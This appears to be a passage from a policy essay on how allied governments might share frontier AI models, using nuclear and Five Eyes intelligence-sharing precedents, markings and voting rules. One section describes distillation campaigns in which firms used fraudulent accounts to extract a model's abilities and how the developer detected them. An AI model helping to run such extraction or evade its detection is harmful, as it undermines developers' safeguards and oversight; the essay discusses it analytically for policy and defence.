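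Britain built a bomb anyway, testing it in October 1952, and began testing hydrogen bombs in 1957. The United States changed its law on 2 July 1958, and the next day the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, which restored the exchange.

The new law, US Congress' *Public Law 85-479*, let the President transfer non-nuclear parts of atomic weapons to an ally by sale, lease or loan, provided that the ally had made "substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". The preamble to the agreement, reproduced in the UK government's *Cooperation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defense Purposes* (1958), states that both countries had made such progress and were making "substantial and material contributions" to their mutual defence. In his memorandum on the proposed agreement, Eisenhower (1958) noted both points about Britain.

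So Britain had to build the weapon before the United States would help with it. The likely reasoning is that sharing parts and designs adds less to the spread of nuclear weapons when the recipient already has its own, and that a recipient with its own programme has results to trade. Refusing Britain in 1958 would also have prevented very little. British progress was probably not the only reason the United States agreed to help. British officials told the historian John Baylis that many American scientists, defence and intelligence officials and politicians shared Eisenhower's view that the McMahon Act had been a mistake, and worked with British colleagues to get rid of it.

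Even then, the United States decided item by item what to share. In Hansard's *United Kingdom and USA Atomic Energy*, from the record of the British parliament, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan explained that US law still barred the transfer of complete weapons and their nuclear components. A questioner asked whether Britain would therefore have to duplicate American production at its own expense. According to Hansard's *Atomic Energy Anglo American Agreement*, a 1959 amendment went further. Once it had been before Congress for sixty days, it would let Britain buy components other than warheads and allow nuclear materials to move in both directions. Within a year of the 1958 agreement, the United States had also made narrower agreements with Canada, France, West Germany, Greece, the Netherlands and Turkey. The British agreement is still in use, and Biden (2024) sent Congress a further revision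 in July 2024 with *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting an Amendment to the 1958 Agreement*.

If Washington applied the 1958 test to frontier models, almost every ally would fail it. Merchant finds that all the models at the true frontier are American, so no ally can point to "substantial progress" of the kind Britain had made. Allies could more easily meet the other condition, making a material contribution, because it doesn't require a frontier model of their own. AISI already contributes by testing American models before release, and the joint work on Kimi K3 gave both governments insight into a Chinese competitor.

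The nuclear precedent is a poor guide to how long an ally should wait for a frontier model. Britain waited twelve years for help with atomic weapons, a technology that aged slowly, but a frontier model would be obsolete after that long. An ally can also use open models in the meantime, whereas Britain had no freely available substitute. Both differences weaken the case for a long embargo, and the availability of open models also weakens the ally's claim that it cannot manage without a transfer.

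Nuclear safety technology was shared much more readily than the weapons themselves. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, note that in the early 1960s the United States gave even the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, the devices that prevent an unauthorised detonation. The early versions were simple enough to explain without exposing anything sensitive about the weapons. Methods for monitoring AI agents or logging their actions might be similarly safe to explain, so a model's owner could offer them to allies that it would never trust with the weights. Other safety work is riskier to share, because some techniques that make a model safer also make it more capable, and tests of a model's knowledge of nuclear or biological weapons contain secrets.

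### Rating the six forms of sharing

The table rates each form of sharing on five questions. "Recall" means the owner can end the recipient's use without the recipient's help. A form "survives a dispute" if the recipient keeps something useful after the owner, or the owner's government, stops cooperating. The column on leaks covers only the damage one leak would do. The likelihood of a leak depends on how well each side protects its sites.

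| Form of sharing | Can the owner recall it? | Can the owner see its use? | Can the recipient inspect it? | Does it survive a dispute? | What does one leak cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | No | No | It can question the tests, but needs access of its own to repeat them | Old results do; new ones stop | Known weaknesses of one model, until the developer repairs them |
| Outputs | No | No | It can check the answers but not the model | Old outputs do; new ones stop | The matter in question; a large archive could also help to train a rival's model |
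| Hosted access | Yes, at once | Yes, unless the contract prevents it | Only by sending prompts | No | Misuse of a stolen account until the owner blocks it, or exposure of the recipient's own questions |
| Model on the partner's soil under its owner's control | Yes, unless the partner's government intervenes | Partly, depending on clearances and the contract | Only as far as the owner allows | Uncertain | The full weights, if the thief reaches them |
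| Weight transfer | No | Only through the recipient's logs | Yes | Yes, but open models may match it in four to eight months | Every use of the model, permanently, and the owner's lead |
| Training methods | No | No | Yes | Yes, if the recipient has enough chips | Part of the developer's lead in this model and later ones |

The first and fourth questions address nearly the same issue from two sides. If the owner can switch a model off on its own, the recipient can lose it in a dispute. Better engineering will not remove that conflict, but the two governments can agree in advance on when the owner may switch the model off.

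Nobody can take back a test report that the recipient has read, but new results depend on somebody having access to the next model, as Washington's brief attempt to hold models back from AISI showed. According to CNA, Washington wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before partners saw the models. So even sharing test results, the lightest form of sharing, can stop for reasons unrelated to any quarrel between the governments.

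The rating for a model hosted on the partner's soil is the least certain. Merchant's doubts about who would control Australia's cloud apply here, and much also depends on whether the owner can disable the machines remotely. A theft from such a site could be as damaging as one after a weight transfer, yet the recipient still lacks full control. This option makes sense when the work is too secret to send abroad and the owner will not hand over a copy of the model.

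Suppose an ally wants to search the software behind its public websites for flaws, and to translate and sort classified intercepts. Hosted access suits the first job because the code is not very secret and the newest model will find the most flaws. The second needs a model on accredited machines in the ally's own country. If the owner withdrew both kinds of access, the ally would have nothing, so it should also ask for weights that it can keep in reserve.

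The owner is most likely to agree if those weights belong to an older model. Once open models match a closed one, sharing the closed model's weights exposes little general capability that an adversary could not already download. The ally would get a fallback of known origin that behaves like the hosted version its staff already use. A fixed delay of, say, eight months would be simple to write into an agreement but risky for offensive cyber, where open models may take longer to catch up. The governments could instead test models jointly and release each model's weights to the partner when an open model matches it on the tasks they worry about most. The developer would still reveal the model's structure and might lose a paying customer, so it would want a fee.

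## Choosing members and dividing control

Whoever designs a sharing arrangement has to choose its members and what each one receives. An owner might give one ally an older model's weights and send ten others only test results. Britain and the United States wrote the terms of the Five Eyes without planning a group of five, and the other three countries joined on less equal terms.

### How two parties became five

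Canada, Australia and New Zealand were Dominions, self-governing countries that shared Britain's monarch. The draft of the 1946 agreement, NSA's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Agreement* (1945), treated the Dominions as neither parties nor third parties. London could make arrangements with their agencies as long as it kept Washington informed. Washington could deal with an Australian or New Zealand agency only through London or with its approval, but could deal with a Canadian agency after obtaining London's views. Any participating Dominion agency had to follow the two parties' rules on outsiders, security and commercial use. At a conference in February and March 1946, the Dominions heard these terms "in so far as they were affected" and accepted them, according to a document quoted in *ATIpper #8* (2017), a post on Lux Ex Umbra, a blog about Canadian signals intelligence.

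Canada soon wanted more. Its signals agency, CSE, writes that the Dominions were meant to be "junior partners", and that both Ottawa and Washington disliked needing British approval to share with each other. The draft required only consultation where Canada was concerned, so either the rule was stricter in practice or CSE's account overstates it. On 27 May 1949 G. G. Crean, who chaired Canada's Communications Research Committee, proposed terms in a letter to his American counterpart, who accepted on 29 June. The Americans had wanted a formal document, but according to a declassified account excerpted by Lux Ex Umbra (2008), Crean won the argument over the agreement's form, while the United States got its way on security procedures.

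The resulting CANUSA agreement differed from UKUSA in its most important clause, on what each side could withhold, although many other clauses were similar and an official Canadian history calls the two agreements "almost identical." Under UKUSA, either side could withhold its methods on its own but needed the other's agreement to withhold products such as decrypted messages. Under Crean's letter, which CSE has published as *CANUSA Agreement* (1949), each side could withhold anything it considered prejudicial to its national interest. The two sides would share most material only if the recipient needed it for a task it had taken on or for its government's intelligence needs. The letter also treated everyone outside the United States and Canada, except the London board, as a third party, which, read literally, included Australia.

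Australia and New Zealand had less independence. According to papers in the London Signal Intelligence Board's file on the mid-1950s revision, both had formally promised to follow the UKUSA rules, and Britain would cooperate only as long as they obeyed its security regulations. Their signals work ran through a joint centre in Melbourne, where GCHQ controlled technical matters. NSA exchanged material directly with the centre, but only on tasks that NSA judged relevant. The two agencies were supposed to share everything on those tasks, though either could withhold material "at its discretion" in special circumstances.

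The entry dates that NSA gives, 1948 for Canada and 1956 for Australia and New Zealand, simplify the history. All three had accepted the main terms in 1946, and Canada's own agreement came in 1949. The five parties also made a signals agreement in 1948, but Lux Ex Umbra's *ATIpper #7* (2017) notes that little is known about it.

Admitting partners task by task would suit a shared model well. A new partner could start with access for defending its own networks and get wider use later, without anyone having to decide whether it is a full member. The Canadian case also shows the risk of making one ally depend on another for access. If Britain held the licence for American models and Canada had to apply through London, Canada and the developers would soon look for a way to bypass London.

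### Why the inner group stayed small

The 1956 text defined third parties as everyone outside the United States and the Commonwealth, so India, Pakistan, South Africa and Ceylon were not third parties, but they did not take part either. Only Canada, Australia and New Zealand counted as "UKUSA-collaborating" countries, and Britain had to ask for American views before it approached any others. The rules for ordinary military secrets were looser. Terms from 1950, in US State Department records, let Britain pass some classified American information to India, Pakistan, South Africa and Ceylon without asking each time, within projects that the British and American governments had both cleared.

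Allies such as Germany, France and Japan are third parties. Their current terms are mostly secret, but the 1956 text shows how the founders meant such relationships to work. Each partner needed the other's agreement before working with a third party. Both had to approve any intelligence given to the third party, and the partner running the relationship had to share the results. An ally could therefore give material to Washington without knowing that it also reached London.

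This probably explains much of why the core never grew. The founders could already get much of what an outside ally had to offer, and admitting that ally would have exposed far more of their own material. A candidate also needed both founders' support. Britain had brought in the three Dominions, but a country outside the Commonwealth had no such sponsor.

The owner of a frontier model would have the same incentive. Once it sells hosted access to an outer group of allies, it gains little by moving any of them to the inner group. An ally in the outer group would do better to ask for something specific, such as early test results or a model hosted in its own territory, than for the title of member.

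### Three plans that reuse the membership for AI

The most modest plan came from the US Congress, where Mike Gallagher and Ro Khanna introduced *H. R. 6425 (Five Eyes countries AI initiative)* (2023) that November. The bill would have created a "Five AIs" working group to compare the countries' military and intelligence AI, test whether their systems worked together, and look for systems to buy jointly. The group would have closed in September 2028 unless the US defence secretary extended it. The *Five AIs Act 2024* (2024) was a nearly identical Senate bill, and neither became law.

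Under the bills, the defence secretary was to "encourage" participation by members of the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council, which the US intelligence inspector general and foreign counterparts set up in 2017. These were strange partners to choose, because watchdogs don't usually build or buy the systems they oversee. The clause on export controls was better. Each country would control, under its own law, the technical data it produced in a joint project. If Australia adapted a shared system, American export rules would not automatically apply to its work, though the defence secretary only had to "seek to ensure" this.

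Breaking Defense (2023) noted that the House bill contained no new money. James Lewis, a former diplomat, told the outlet that Five Eyes working groups on emerging technology already existed. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute thought the bill a good framework for considering how the five countries would use AI militarily, but warned that levelling the field between allies could slow American progress relative to China. Gallagher's office called the bill a "stepping stone", which seems fair, because it would have given officials a place to meet but would not have given any ally access to a model.

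*An international project to develop AGI*, from the research organisation Forethought, is far more ambitious. It proposes that governments develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people, through one jointly owned body modelled on the satellite organisation Intelsat. The body would hire one or more companies to build the models but would own the results. The founders would be the Five Eyes plus four countries that matter to chip production: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could buy in later. The author calls the proposal work in progress and "almost certainly off-base in the specifics", but it usefully includes numbers that readers can check.

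In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a third plan, a partnership between the US government, its allies and the large Western AI and chip companies. Belfield's closest analogy is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies joined at one of three tiers. A country's tier reflected how much it paid, and affected how much technology it received, which contracts its firms could bid for and how soon it got aircraft. Belfield acknowledges that the programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

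| | Five AIs bills | Forethought | Belfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | The Five Eyes | The Five Eyes, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany as founders; others may join | The US with allies such as the UK, EU states, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, plus companies |
| Ownership | No shared model; each country controls its own technical data | The project owns the models; members and companies own shares in the project | A public-private partnership, with costs shared among governments and companies |
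| Votes | None; a US defence official leads | By shareholding, with 52% for the US | Governments decide jointly |
| Computers | None | Half in the US, half in founding members' territory | Concentrated at highly secure sites, perhaps a single cluster |
| Limits on outside development | None | Training above 10^27 operations needs the project's approval | A separate agreement would deny advanced chips to states without certified AI regulation |

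Forethought's threshold counts the arithmetic operations used in training and is about 50 times Belfield's figure for GPT-4. Forethought would also split the encrypted weights among the founders so that no single government held a usable copy. The leaders of every founding country would have access to a switch that disables the data centres. Forethought admits in a footnote that the United States might refuse the switch. As a fallback, each founder would own some of the chips and be able to destroy its own.

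### Who can block a decision

Forethought's proposal gives the United States 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. It reserves 10% for all countries in good standing and lets later members and companies buy the remaining 23%. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority of votes, while major decisions, such as choosing the developer or releasing a model's weights, need two-thirds. The proposal's summary also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree to a major decision, but the draft treaty omits this rule.

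Suppose the United States wants to release a model's weights. It has 52 of the 100 votes and needs 66.7, so it must find 14.7 more. The table assumes that the eight allied founders split their 15 votes equally, at just under 1.9 each, and that governments hold and vote all the other shares.

| Countries in favour | Votes | Draft treaty | With the founders' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| US alone | 52 | Fails | Fails |
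| US and all eight allied founders | 67 | Passes | Passes |
| US and seven allied founders | 65.1 | Fails | Fails |
| US and every country outside the founding group | 85 | Passes | Fails: one founder of nine |
| US, five allied founders and the buyers of the 23% | 84.4 | Passes | Passes: six founders of nine |
| Everyone except the US | 48 | Fails | Fails |

Under the draft treaty, the United States can block any major decision by itself, but the eight allied founders cannot block one even if they all vote together, because Washington can find the votes it needs among later members. The founders' rule, which the draft omits, would let any four of the nine founders block a major decision, whatever their shareholdings. Adding that rule would help Canada or the Netherlands more than any increase in voting shares they could realistically negotiate.

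The American share of the vote also depends on who buys the 23%, because companies may own shares but may not vote them. If companies bought the whole block and the project counted only shares that could vote, the United States would hold 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, enough to pass major decisions alone under the draft treaty. The same would happen before anyone bought the block if unsold shares didn't count. The drafters could prevent both by fixing the voting total at 100.

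Ordinary decisions may matter even more, because the United States wins all of them with 52% of the vote. The draft's list of major decisions does not include approving another country's large training run, and it doesn't clearly include changing the 10^27 threshold. As worded, the draft could therefore let Washington decide how large a model its partners may train, which is in tension with Forethought's aim that no single country should control the technology. An ally negotiating such a treaty should read the list of major decisions before it argues about voting percentages.

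### Deep trust or the chip supply chain

The case for limiting membership to the Five Eyes is strongest when members will hold model weights, because each country with a copy is another place where a thief could steal the whole model. The five also have long experience with common rules for handling secrets, and fewer governments would have to agree before an arrangement could start. These advantages do not depend on members having chip factories.

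But a group of five could not do much about models trained elsewhere. None of America's four partners makes the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them. According to Belfield, most of the supply chain between American chip designers and American cloud companies is in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. At many steps, only one to three companies in the world can do the work, while the sensitive nuclear goods under international export rules each have between six and 59 manufacturers. A coalition that includes these four countries could slow an outsider's training run by refusing to supply it. Including them would also give the allies bargaining power with the United States, which needs those suppliers too.

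The two plans differ on Taiwan, home of TSMC, the most important chipmaker. Belfield lists Taiwan among the allies. Forethought leaves it out of the founding group but would let it invest as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses at the World Trade Organization, perhaps with cheaper shares in return for its factories. A group that excludes Taiwan would not fully control the chip supply chain.

The smaller group looks better for sharing existing models, with a wider group getting hosted access and test results. States in the chip supply chain become essential once the members want to limit what others train. In return for restricting their own companies' sales, these states would expect votes, guaranteed access or money, though they would not necessarily need the model weights.

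### With or without the United States

A group that includes the United States has access to the best models, and most of its members already depend on Washington for their security. Belfield expects allies to strongly prefer such a group. He scores a private project, a national one and an American-led allied one on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second to the national project on security, and last on feasibility. These scores are one author's judgements, and the feasibility score deserves the most attention. One of his main arguments for including allies is cost sharing, but he notes that companies are already willing to invest tens of billions of dollars, so Washington may not need the allies' money.

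The argument for a group of middle powers is that no member could switch off the others' access the way Washington cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models in June 2026. Belfield suggests such a group could combine Dutch and East Asian chip technology, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. He also cites a report that the European Commission was considering €100 billion for AI research over five to seven years. Even the threat of such a project might persuade Washington to offer better terms. Forethought cites Airbus as a precedent. European countries founded it partly to avoid an American monopoly in airliners, and it now has most of the market.

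However, Airbus had decades to catch up, while a middle-power AI project would have to catch a frontier that moves every few months. Belfield's main doubt is about defence, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American protection against China. He doubts that they could replace it themselves or that Britain or France would replace it for them. He calls the project "very much a second-best alternative". Some G7 discussions have concerned access for "trusted partners", but the G7 is not an easy substitute because it includes the United States and leaves out the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan.

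Middle powers could start by jointly testing and adapting the best open models and running them on computers in their own countries, which would cost much less than training a frontier model. Open models are perhaps four to eight months behind the frontier for general work, so this would give members a usable reserve if they lost access to American models. They would not have to leave an American-led group to do it, just as Canada's 1949 agreement with Washington did not require it to give up its arrangements with London.

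## Controlling what partners pass on

Limiting a group's membership protects its secrets only if the members keep them inside the group. The Five Eyes have two overlapping rules for this. Under the third-party rule, a member needs the supplier's consent before passing shared intelligence to anyone outside the five. Originator control is broader, because the supplier keeps the right to decide who sees its material and how they use it, even among members. Both rules depend on people knowing whose material they hold, which becomes harder once a partner has used one AI model to train another.

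### The rule in the agreements

The founders' rule was stricter than the one people usually describe today. The 1956 text in NSA's *Appendices to the UKUSA Agreement* (1955) required joint approval for any release to a third party, even of a partner's own work. Britain apparently needed American consent to give Norway a message that British staff had intercepted and decrypted by themselves.

Whether a partner needed consent to share material within the group depended on who had produced it. Britain could pass messages it had decrypted itself to Australia, but it had promised not to pass on American ones without American consent, "except as may be agreed from time to time". The Americans made the same promise about British items.

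Under the two governments' 1961 security agreement, as Privacy International quotes it, the recipient may not release information to a third government without the supplier's approval, and may not use it "for other than the purpose given". The limit on purpose gets less attention than the limit on audience, but it matters more for AI. A partner that receives a report to help it track a ship does not obviously have permission to train a model on it.

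According to NSA's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Security and Dissemination Regulations* (1946), the time limit for protecting this intelligence "never expires". Even if a newspaper published a secret, officials had to stay silent until they received explicit notice that they could speak.

### Markings, requests and edited versions

In daily work, staff follow the markings on a document. ODNI's *ICD 710*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US agencies, calls standard markings the primary means of protecting sources and methods. ODNI's *Application of Dissemination Controls* defines most of those that matter to foreign partners:

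- NOFORN: no foreign government or person may receive the information in any form without the originating agency's prior consent.
- REL TO USA, followed by a list of countries: the agency has approved release to those countries and no others. "FVEY" in the list stands for the five partners.
- DISPLAY ONLY: officials may show the information to the listed countries but may not leave them a copy.
- RELIDO: the originator lets a designated disclosure official decide.
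- ORCON: the originator controls further distribution. If a document is marked both ORCON and REL TO, the foreign recipients on the original distribution may have it, but nobody may send it further without asking.

CIA's *DCID 1/7, ORCON Control Marking* gives ORCON's earlier, longer name as "Dissemination and Extraction of Information Controlled by Originator", under a directive in force from October 1975. "Extraction" covers copying a few facts into a new report and discarding the original. Training a model on a document is a new kind of extraction and is much harder to trace.

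Suppose a US military command wants to give Australia an NSA report marked NOFORN. It asks NSA for permission. Under ODNI's *Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence*, NSA should generally answer a routine request within seven working days. It may agree only if Australia is likely to protect the report and unlikely to use it in ways that harm American interests. If NSA refuses, it must explain why in writing, and the command can propose different wording. The Director of National Intelligence settles disputes that the agencies cannot resolve themselves.

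An agency can often solve the problem by putting a less sensitive version below a "tearline" and sending only that part to wider readers. The practice is as old as the partnership. Under rules from 1946, an official outside the secret circle could receive an item in wartime only if the author had carefully left out names, times, positions and other details from the decrypted text. Canada's CSE similarly protects citizens' privacy by normally replacing a Canadian's name with a phrase such as "a named Canadian". A partner that wants the name must show that it has the authority and an operational reason. The partner must ask again before sharing the name outside the Five Eyes.

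A recipient may also need permission to act on a report, because the action can expose the source. NSA's 1946 rules required a commander who planned to attack a target found through codebreaking to send reconnaissance first, where practicable, or use another deception, so that the enemy would have another explanation for how the target was found. A temporary tactical advantage did not usually justify risking the source.

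### Two tests of the rule

In the Binyam Mohamed case, a British court eventually overrode the country that had supplied the intelligence. Mohamed, an Ethiopian who had lived in Britain, was arrested in Pakistan in 2002 and later held by the United States at Guantánamo Bay. He asked the High Court in London to make the British government hand over documents that might support his claim that he had confessed under torture. The court ruled for him in 2008 but left out of its public judgment seven paragraphs summarising what American officials had told Britain's Security Service about his treatment in custody.

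David Miliband, the foreign secretary, argued that publishing the paragraphs would lead the United States to share less. The paragraphs identified no agent and revealed no secret method, so the dispute was about who controlled their release. On 10 February 2010 the Court of Appeal ordered publication. An American judge had already published findings about the same treatment, which strongly influenced the court's decision. Under the 1946 rules, earlier publication would not have affected whether the material could be released.

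Parliament responded with the Justice and Security Act 2013. It allowed judges in civil cases to hear sensitive evidence in closed sessions, without the claimant or his own lawyers, while a security-cleared advocate represents his interests. It also stopped courts from ordering the disclosure of sensitive intelligence in the kind of action Mohamed had brought. Ministers argued for the law partly to reassure allies. The fear of receiving less intelligence was enough to change British law, though there is no good public measure of how much the United States actually held back.

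Canadian police did not impose the usual conditions when they shared information about Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer born in Syria. American officials detained him at a New York airport in September 2002, held him for 12 days and sent him to Syria, where his jailers tortured him. A Canadian public inquiry reported in 2006 that the federal police had given American agencies their investigation files without written limits on further use, and had wrongly described Arar as an Islamic extremist suspected of links to al-Qaeda. The inquiry found that the Americans had very likely relied on Canadian information. Canada later apologised and paid Arar C$10.5 million.

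A marking would have required the Americans to ask before using the files to deport Arar. It would not have corrected the false description, but someone in Ottawa might have noticed the error or objected when asked. Privacy International, usually a critic of the third-party rule, cites Arar's case as an example of the misuse the rule can help prevent. Canada issued a directive in 2011 on sharing information that might lead to mistreatment, but according to Lux Ex Umbra (2022), CSE's process for applying it excluded normal sharing with the Five Eyes.

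No court enforces the third-party rule between governments. A supplier whose partner breaks it can only complain and share less. The threat to share less works best for the country that supplies the most, which is why Britain worried so much about American displeasure in 2010. Canada had much less to withhold from Washington. With frontier models, the imbalance would be greater, and the threat would also be effective because the partner would soon want the next version.

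A supplier can only punish a breach it discovers. If a newspaper prints part of an intelligence report, the agency that wrote the report will recognise the facts, but a developer may not recognise its model's abilities in another model with a different name and different weights.

### How training on outputs copies a model

Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs and does not require access to the teacher's weights. The developer sends the teacher a large set of prompts and saves the answers. A training algorithm then adjusts the student's weights to make it more likely to produce those answers. With enough varied examples, the student also gets better at similar questions that were not in the set.

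The teacher can also write out the intermediate steps behind an answer, which gives the student a method to imitate as well as a result. It can score the student's own attempts, and the student can learn from those scores. Someone who has the weights can also train the student to match the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next word, which contain more information than the one word it chose.

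Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published evidence in the same month of Chinese companies distilling American models on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns in which three companies had more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

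DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade responses against a set of criteria. MiniMax concentrated on coding and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, the company redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other firms. Single prompts often looked harmless, but the campaigns stood out because they repeated the same narrow kind of request tens of thousands of times.

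This is good evidence that rivals consider the technique worth a great deal of trouble, but weaker evidence of how much they gained, because Anthropic does not measure how much the student models improved. The company also has an interest in the answer, since it supports the export controls that it says distillation undermines. Its warning that copied models are "unlikely to retain" the original's safeguards is a plausible prediction, but it reports no tests of it.

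An ally with hosted access would not need fraudulent accounts to distill a model. If the 16 million exchanges averaged 5,000 tokens each, they would total 80 billion tokens, about a quarter of the monthly maximum that OpenAI has quoted for NATO. A cap on volume would therefore either hamper ordinary government work or fail to prevent distillation. Looking for suspicious patterns works better, but the developer has to see the prompts, and an intelligence agency will not want to show them. As a compromise, the agency could run the developer's detection software on its own site and report only the alerts.

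### What should inherit the restriction

An agreement has to say how far the owner's control extends beyond the original file. That control should be broad enough to stop a partner from giving away the model's abilities in another form, without giving an American company a veto over every British document its model helped to write. The table lists a suggested default for each thing a partner might produce.

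| Item | Should the model owner's restriction apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, including compressed copies | Yes, in full | Anyone who has them can run and alter the model |
| Fine-tuned version | Yes, along with any restrictions on the new training data | It contains most of the original and may reveal some of the data |
| Model trained on outputs | Yes, until freely available models match it | It has some of the original's abilities, perhaps without the safeguards |
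| Synthetic data, meaning examples a model writes for training | Yes | Whoever receives it can train a derived model |
| Test results | Only for details that would help an attacker | Other governments and users need to know about the risks |
| Ordinary answers | No, apart from a ban on collecting them to train models | The partner could not work if each one needed consent |

Whether answers count as ordinary output or synthetic data depends on how they are used, because the same thousand translations could go to analysts or into a training run. The 1961 agreement's limit on purpose is a useful template. The partner would promise at the start not to train on the answers, and would have to ask permission if it later wanted to.

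Ordinary answers may still need protection for other reasons. A translated cable keeps the original's marking. A newly discovered software flaw is a harder case, because American agencies might be using the same flaw against an adversary. The old practice of asking before acting makes sense there, provided the partner can always repair its own systems.

### A worked case: from Washington to London to Tokyo

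Suppose an American developer sends the weights of a closed model to a British intelligence agency. The agency fine-tunes the model on intercepted messages so that it can translate and sort them. It then uses the fine-tuned model to train a smaller one that is cheaper to run. Japan follows some of the same targets and asks for a copy.

Before a model can be transferred to Britain, the developer has to consent because it owns the model, and the US government has to allow the export. They cannot just mark the file "REL TO USA, GBR", because ODNI's guidance covers only intelligence and related information, and a commercial model is neither. The licence must create an equivalent restriction and bind the British government to it. Honest staff can then check a label to see where the model may go, but preventing theft or carelessness requires technical controls, such as encrypted weights that only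 registered machines can unlock and a log of every copy. Those controls are weak against the receiving agency itself, because it runs the machines.

**Fine-tuning.** The licence should state whether the agency may alter the model. The agency must also ask whoever supplied the intercepts for permission to train on them. If some came from NSA and others from Canada's CSE, both have a claim over how they are used, and may not have agreed to training when they shared them. US practice is to mark a whole document according to its most protected part. Likewise, one restricted batch of Canadian messages would restrict the entire fine-tuned model. Unlike a paragraph in a report, what a model learned from one batch of messages cannot be reliably found and removed.

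The best technical control is to keep data from different sources separate. Some fine-tuning methods leave the original weights unchanged and store the adjustments in a small separate file called an adapter. The agency could train one adapter on its own intercepts and another on its partners', and load both for internal work. This is about as close as a model can come to a tearline. A register of the data used to train each adapter would show whom to ask later.

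The 1961 agreement also restricted the use of outside contractors. A firm controlled from a third country could not receive a classified contract unless the government releasing the information made an exception. If the agency hired a Japanese-owned company to do the fine-tuning, it would have to consider Japanese access well before the Japanese government requested anything.

Training a smaller model on the original's answers requires the developer's consent again, because the smaller model takes some of its abilities from the original. NSA and CSE must also consent if their intercepts were used to train the original or to prompt it. Someone has to attach any marking to the smaller model, because markings do not carry over automatically. The developer cannot observe this training, since the agency sends no traffic to the developer's servers. It could require logs of large training runs and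 of bulk exports of answers, and pay for occasional inspections. Similar behaviour in the two models might suggest that one was trained on the other, but would rarely prove it.

To release the model to Japan, Britain now needs the consent of the developer, the US government, NSA and CSE, as well as its own ministers' approval. If the partners treated the model as communications intelligence, the 1956 rule would require American approval even if every training example had been British. Involving Japan in the training would not necessarily remove the need for American approval, because the 1950 terms in US State Department records extended their safeguards to information that Britain and the United States developed jointly with a third nation.

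Japan would have to accept the same limits on purpose and onward transfer. A marking such as "REL TO USA, CAN, GBR, JPN" would record the decision, but once Japan had the file, only the threat of losing future models would enforce it. Britain could keep more control by running the small model on its own machines and letting Japanese analysts send it messages. This resembles DISPLAY ONLY, except that the analysts would keep the answers and could train other models on them.

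If Britain asked NSA, CSE, the developer and the US government in turn, and each took seven working days to answer, the process would take 28 working days, or more than five weeks. That is a long time to wait for a small translation model that open models may soon match. Asking everyone at once would help, but it would help more if the agency decided before training that Japan might want a copy. The agency could then train the small model from the original weights, using only public foreign-language text. This model would probably sort intercepts less well, but NSA and CSE would have no claim over it.

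Software could also handle some routine decisions. ODNI's *ORCON Need-To-Know Access* turns the rules for originator-controlled files into instructions that computers can apply, because offices had interpreted the same policies differently. A similar system could refuse to copy a model to a machine in an unapproved country, but it could not recognise a derived model that nobody had registered.

### The cost to research and accountability

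The right of consent that protects sources can also be used to hide mistakes. Privacy International says governments have applied the third-party rule to their own oversight bodies, so a watchdog may need a foreign agency's permission to see what its own country's agency received, and the foreign agency is unlikely to give it. When courts accept this reasoning, they can harm people like Mohamed, who was trying to prove that he had been mistreated. The evidence was in reports that neither government wanted to publish.

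A model under originator control could create a similar problem. If the British agency's small model mistranslated a message, an innocent man could end up on watch lists in three countries. To find the cause, an investigator would need the message, the model and the training records, which might belong to four different originators. Japan might know only that the warning came from a British system. As in Arar's case, each recipient could treat the error as a partner's considered judgement.

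Safety research would also suffer, though less visibly. Outside researchers find weaknesses that a developer has missed or has a commercial reason to play down. If sharing any test result required the owner's consent, AISI might be unable to warn other governments about a flaw in an American model or publish findings that embarrassed the company. Derived models most need outside testing, because fine-tuning and distillation can weaken safeguards that the original developer tested carefully.

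The argument for strict control is strong for model weights but much weaker for test results. A single breach of the weights can't be undone, and keeping them secret hinders researchers relatively little if they can still test the model through hosted access. With test results, developers can reasonably ask for time to repair a flaw before details are published, and governments may need to keep tests involving biological weapons secret for longer. Neither reason justifies an indefinite veto on disclosing that a model failed.

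Privacy International suggests adding an exception to sharing agreements so that oversight bodies in both countries can review shared information. An agreement to share AI models should include this exception and extend it to AISI and its counterparts, giving them access to derived models and the agency's records of how it trained them. It should also let the testers publish their general results after a fixed period, say 90 days, and let the owner ask them to leave out only details that would help someone repeat an attack. Courts should be able to order a test of a model whose output contributed to a person's detention, in a closed session if necessary. Developers will rightly object that more people would handle their property, but most of these people would only need to run the model, not hold a copy.

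## Setting common security standards

A marking such as REL TO specifies who may see a document. But a partner that obeys every marking can still lose the document to a burglar, a wiretap or a spy on its staff, so each Five Eyes member depends on how well the other four protect what it sends them. The founders therefore agreed on a single set of security principles, which each country turned into its own rules.

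### One set of principles, several rule books

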